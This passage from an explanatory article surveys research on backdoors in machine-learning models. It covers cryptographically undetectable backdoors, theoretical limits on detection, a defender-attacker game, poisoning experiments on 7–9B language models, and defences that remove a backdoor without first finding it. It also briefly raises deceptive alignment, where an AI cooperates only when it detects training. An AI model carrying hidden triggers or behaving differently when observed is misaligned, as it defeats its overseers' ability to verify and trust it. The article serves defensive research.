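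But the protocol can't be expected to catch a trigger that is already in the client's data. Suppose the client unknowingly supplies the CIFAR-10 images with 500 red squares. Every honest server will return a model that has learned the backdoor, and these models will be much alike. The distances between them will be small, so the client will correctly conclude that the servers followed instructions, but won't detect the backdoor. Jia and colleagues didn't test this case because their attacker is the server, not whoever supplied the data.

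In some runs of one experiment, the weights already contained a backdoor at the start of the repeated stretch of training, and the test correctly did not identify any honest server as the source. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the finished model is clean.

An investigator who already has a candidate trigger could retrain the model honestly and try the trigger on the result. If it works again, it came from the data, the starting weights or the recipe. Retraining without the suspected examples would then show whether they were responsible, much as Murray and colleagues did for Tülu 3's false denials. If the trigger doesn't work, the original trainer becomes a suspect, but the investigator would need to retrain several times because an accidental trigger may appear in some training runs and not in others. Each run could be very expensive for a large language model.

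Even when retraining identifies the examples that cause a trigger, someone still has to find out where they came from. Training a model without the 798 birthday cake images in CC3M could show whether they cause the trigger, but someone would have to examine the web pages they came from to find out whether anyone put them online for that purpose.

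## What do mathematical proofs say about detecting backdoors?

Every detector described so far works on some backdoors and fails on others, and an attacker who knows the detector can often evade it. A proof can cover all detectors or all attacks at once, but only for the models and tasks it defines. Some proofs show that detection is impossible, and others show that defence is possible. These results are compatible because they concern different tasks for the defender, such as judging a whole model or a single input.

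### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues, who introduced the key-based definition, proved three results about undetectable backdoors. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

| Kind of model | What the detector can see | What the proof assumes |
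|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the model's answers | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | All the weights and the training data | It is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random network |

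The result that applies to any classifier relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves differently only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a user without the key would have to forge one to see anything unusual. Even someone who reads the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But they might notice that the model contains a signature check, so the result covers only detection methods that rely solely on the model's outputs.

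In the two results for full access, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. These numbers contain a pattern that the attacker knows, but telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these two results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A detector can use that distribution as a description of an honest model, but nobody has such a description for the weights of a pretrained network. Later work extends the results to arbitrary networks and language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

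These proofs don't show that the red square backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data will usually fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because methods like Spectral Signatures can find them.

### How these backdoors differ from adversarial examples

An attacker with the key makes a small change to an input and gets a wrong answer, which is also a description of an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences from the adversarial examples that arise naturally in training:

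1. Suppose honest training always produced models without adversarial examples. An attacker could still produce a model that looks the same but in which every input has one.
2. Anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, while the backdoor requires a secret key.
3. The backdoor can be there even if the trainer proves that they ran the right algorithm, because tampering with the random numbers is enough. A client would have to supply those numbers or check where they came from.
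4. The backdoor needs a much smaller change. For an input made up of $d$ numbers, a natural adversarial example takes a change of size about $\sqrt{d}$, and the backdoor only about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 compared with 2.5, ignoring constant factors.

The claim about the secret key was too strong for the cosine networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in those networks than the key provides. This also casts doubt on the difference in size, at least for that construction. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over outsiders. The signature-based backdoor does need its key, although an outsider may be able to find ordinary adversarial examples in the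 same model.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result in which the key does matter. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into a smaller number $m$. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer's secret is a list of numbers $z$ such that, for every input $x$,

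$$\lVert M(x + z) - M(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

where $M$ is the model and $\delta$ is very small. Adding $z$ changes the input a great deal and the output hardly at all, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In a small test on pictures of clothing, the output for an altered ankle boot was much closer to the output for the original picture than the output for another ankle boot was.

This backdoor is undetectable even to a detector with unlimited computing time, apart from a small error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m/n}$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no outsider using an efficient algorithm can find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

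Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but nobody knows where they are. The honest and the backdoored network therefore hardly differ, even in their weights, so an investigator examining the backdoored one would have nothing to find, however good the tools. It is backdoored because its trainer knows $z$. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this knowledge to prove ownership, since anyone can check $z$ by running the model on two inputs.

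Pichler and colleagues reach their limit on detection from the training set without any cryptography. The limit also applies to detectors that have only the model, since the model contains no more information about the poisoning than the training set does. Let $|\mathcal{X}|$ be the number of possible examples, $\alpha$ the error rate the detector must achieve, and $\beta$ the overlap allowed between clean and poisoned data. For large $|\mathcal{X}|$, the number of training examples must be at least about

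$$\sqrt{\beta\, |\mathcal{X}| \ln \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

There are $256^{3072}$ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. Even for an overlap of 1% and an error rate of 25%, the formula gives a number with more than 3,600 digits. But there is no limit if $\beta = 0$, meaning poisoned examples never look like anything in the clean data, which is nearly true of the images with red squares.

### A game about a single input

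A user may only need to know whether to trust a model's answer on a particular input, not whether the model has a backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) frame this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class $\mathcal{F}$.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$.
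2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, which must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input $x$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw further inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, but doesn't know whether the pair is the honest one or the backdoored one. The defender wins by accepting the honest pair or rejecting the backdoored one. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

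The trigger in this game is one complete input, not a pattern that the attacker can add to any input. It comes from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as ordinary inputs, so a picture with a red square can be the trigger only if $\mathcal{D}$ includes such pictures.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues use a simple class of functions to show why the order of the steps matters. Each function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Let $\mathbb{1}_a$ be the function that returns 1 on input $a$, and suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs.

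If the rules instead let the attacker know the trigger $x^*$ before choosing the original function, the attacker can choose $f = \mathbb{1}_{x^*}$, which outputs 1 only on the trigger, and $f^* = \mathbb{1}_b$, which outputs 1 only on a random other input $b$. The two functions disagree on just 2 of the 1,024 inputs, $x^*$ and $b$, so this choice is allowed for $\varepsilon = 2/1024$.

If the coin selects the honest pair, the defender receives a function with one special input at a random place, along with an unrelated random input. If it selects the backdoored pair, the defender receives the same kind of function and input, because $b$ is random and unrelated to $x^*$. The two cases differ slightly in how often the input is the special one, but a small adjustment removes that difference, so no method can do better than guessing. The attacker has in effect labelled the odd function the original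 and the repaired one backdoored, and neither function contains evidence against those labels. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely could do the same.

Under the real rules, the attacker must choose some $f = \mathbb{1}_a$ before the trigger is drawn. The trigger $x^*$ then almost certainly differs from $a$, so $f(x^*) = 0$ and the attacker must make $f^*(x^*) = 1$. Only $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ in the class does this. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input received. This fails only if the random input given with the original function is $a$, or if the trigger is $a$, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

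Even under the real rules, a backdoor is defined only as a departure from the original function $f$. If $f$ already responds oddly to some input, the defender must accept that response. For example, $f$ could be an ImageNet classifier that calls a dog a tennis ball because of a natural trigger, and a defender who rejected that answer would lose. The game thus formalizes a definition based on history. It separates planted from natural behaviour by stipulating which function came first, which real investigators usually don't know.

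### When a defender with unlimited time can win

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The class above has a VC dimension of 1, because any single input can get a 0 or a 1 but no function gives 1 to two different inputs. A class that can label some set of 100 inputs in all $2^{100}$ ways has a VC dimension of at least 100.

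Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\, \varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. A coin toss already achieves a confidence of one half.

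The limit exists because a backdoored function in a flexible class can look just like a clean one. Suppose the class can label 100 inputs in any way, and the attacker makes those the only inputs that occur. The attacker picks one of the $2^{100}$ labelings at random as $f$ and flips the label on the trigger to get $f^*$, so that $\varepsilon = 1/100$. The flipped labeling is just as random as the original, so the defender has no reason to prefer either.

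For smaller $\varepsilon$, the defender can win by learning and voting. The defender draws a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. It repeats this many times with new samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so the predictions mostly reflect the original function, even though the defender has never seen it.

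For example, let the VC dimension be 100 and $\varepsilon$ be one in a million. The proof uses samples of $m - 1$ inputs, with $m \approx 1/(5\varepsilon) = 200{,}000$. At most a fifth of samples then contain an input on which the functions disagree, and the prediction method is otherwise wrong with probability at most $100/m$, or 0.05%. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about $1 - 300/m$, or 99.85%, of games.

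The guarantee is much weaker for large neural networks. Their VC dimension can grow with the number of weights, so the theorem may guarantee nothing unless the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time.

### When computing time is limited

If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions and vote as before. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that such a class can also be defended efficiently, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

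The converse is false, since a class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared table of random answers. One example is a class whose functions read their answers from different parts of the table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, because the answers on some inputs reveal nothing about the others. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function $f^*$ close enough to the original $f$, and the defender can accept every function. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived. They also give a version in which each function's description may include one exception. The attacker can then make a valid backdoor, but the defender can find it by reading the description.

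Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends in a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the number of questions on the input's path.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. If the trigger reaches a leaf after $k$ questions in $f$ and after $k^*$ questions in $f^*$, then at least a $2^{-(k + k^*)}$ share of all inputs match the trigger on all those questions. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, so $k + k^*$ must be at least 40, and one of the two paths must have at least 20 questions. In the original tree, a random input has a path that long with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%, so a long path is a good reason to reject.

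This defence uses the way the tree arrived at its answer, without learning anything or running the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, but they also show that detection won't always be so easy. They describe a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every part of the formula receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. On the trigger, each part behaves in an ordinary way, and only the parts' behaviour together is unusual.

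Under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can carry out practically any fast computation. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. The attacker scrambles both the original circuit and a version with one changed answer. An efficient defender can do essentially no better than guess, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always succeed, because the VC dimension of these circuits is tiny compared with the number of possible inputs.

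However, the defender could easily spot the trigger if they had the secret number from which the attacker built the original circuit. A record of how a function was made can therefore let a defender detect a trigger that they couldn't find by any efficient inspection of the finished function.

Christiano and colleagues study this game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of being in training. They point out that in deceptive alignment, unlike in the game, training itself produces the behaviour and nobody inserts it at a random trigger, so a defence that relearns the function may learn the same behaviour again. The same problem applies to accidental triggers in general. If a network learns from many tennis ball pictures that a yellow ball means "tennis ball", a new network trained on the first one's answers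 will probably learn this too, and the vote will not reveal the error.

### Can poisoned data plant a cryptographic backdoor?

The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues involve tampering with the model or its random numbers. An attacker who can only poison data has less power, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves for attacks in which information about the trigger enters training only through labels. Let $V(x) = 1$ if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the attacker's set of examples labelled according to this rule. Training on $S$ produces a model, and $B$ checks whether the target behaviour occurs. Then

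$$h_S(x) = B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S), x\big)$$

is itself a program that has learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training and get an equally good one. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way, because the victim's model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was a cryptographically hard problem, both stayed at chance.

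The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has one. It assumes that the defender already has labelled examples containing the trigger, and it doesn't help a defender who has never seen an attack find a first example. A trigger can be like a made-up password, which is very easy to learn from examples but may be nearly impossible to guess.

A defender also cannot infer from a high attack success rate how long it will take to find a trigger. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) construct two families of classifiers whose triggers succeed equally often, although finding a working trigger takes far more queries in one family than in the other.

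### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove any backdoor without first checking for one to washing hands without first checking for germs.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeps only the last two digits of the result, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, we pick a random number, say 60. We use the calculator to find 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which wraps around to 65. Then we use it to add 77 and 65, which gives 42. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the final result is right more than half the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the calculator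 always gets 17 + 25 wrong.

The method replaces a question that an attacker may have chosen with random questions, on which the calculator is usually right, so the defender doesn't have to look for the faulty inputs. To apply this to machine learning, the defender needs a similar relation between the correct answers to different inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, such as a house price that rises by a fixed amount for each square metre. To get the price for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, at distances $r$ and $r'$ from it. If the model gives them the prices $p$ and $p'$, then extending the line back to $x^*$ gives the estimate

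$$\frac{r'p - r\,p'}{r' - r}$$

The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The points must follow the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so that the model is usually accurate on them. A wrong price planted at $x^*$ then has no effect, because the method almost never queries the model at or near $x^*$.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed countering backdoors by averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This removes a backdoor only if the attacker's change to the input is smaller than the defender's alterations. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

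The method for linear functions needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the size of the input. But for an input with $n$ features, the theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the model is usually accurate to within $\delta/20n$. With 100 features, guaranteeing a house price to within $10,000 requires a model that is usually within $5 of the correct price. An improved version somewhat reduces how fast the error grows with the number of features if the noise in the true prices is harmless, and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

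They have a similar result for polynomials, though the error grows much more. They also have a method that replaces the whole model for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. This method uses the suspect model only to find which input patterns matter, then estimates each pattern's weight from clean data, so the attacker's choices have practically no influence on the result.

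In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random, whereas Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the task. They also let the defender's final answer differ from the original model's, as long as it is accurate on average and practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

This guarantee doesn't depend on where the model's faults came from. Here, a backdoor means any adversarial choice among the models that are accurate enough on average, and the proof covers every such model. That includes a model with an accidental trigger, so the defence would work equally well on it, and nobody would have to decide whether the trigger was planted. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a few labelled examples, but generally has to assume that the task has the required structure.

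Many tasks may not have this kind of structure. If the correct answers were completely random, knowing some of them would not help predict the rest, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that repairing a suspect model would then take about as many examples as training a new one. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), from the notes for an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, lists as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. For example, there is no obvious way to change a question to a chatbot that corresponds to adding 60 to one number and subtracting 60 from another.
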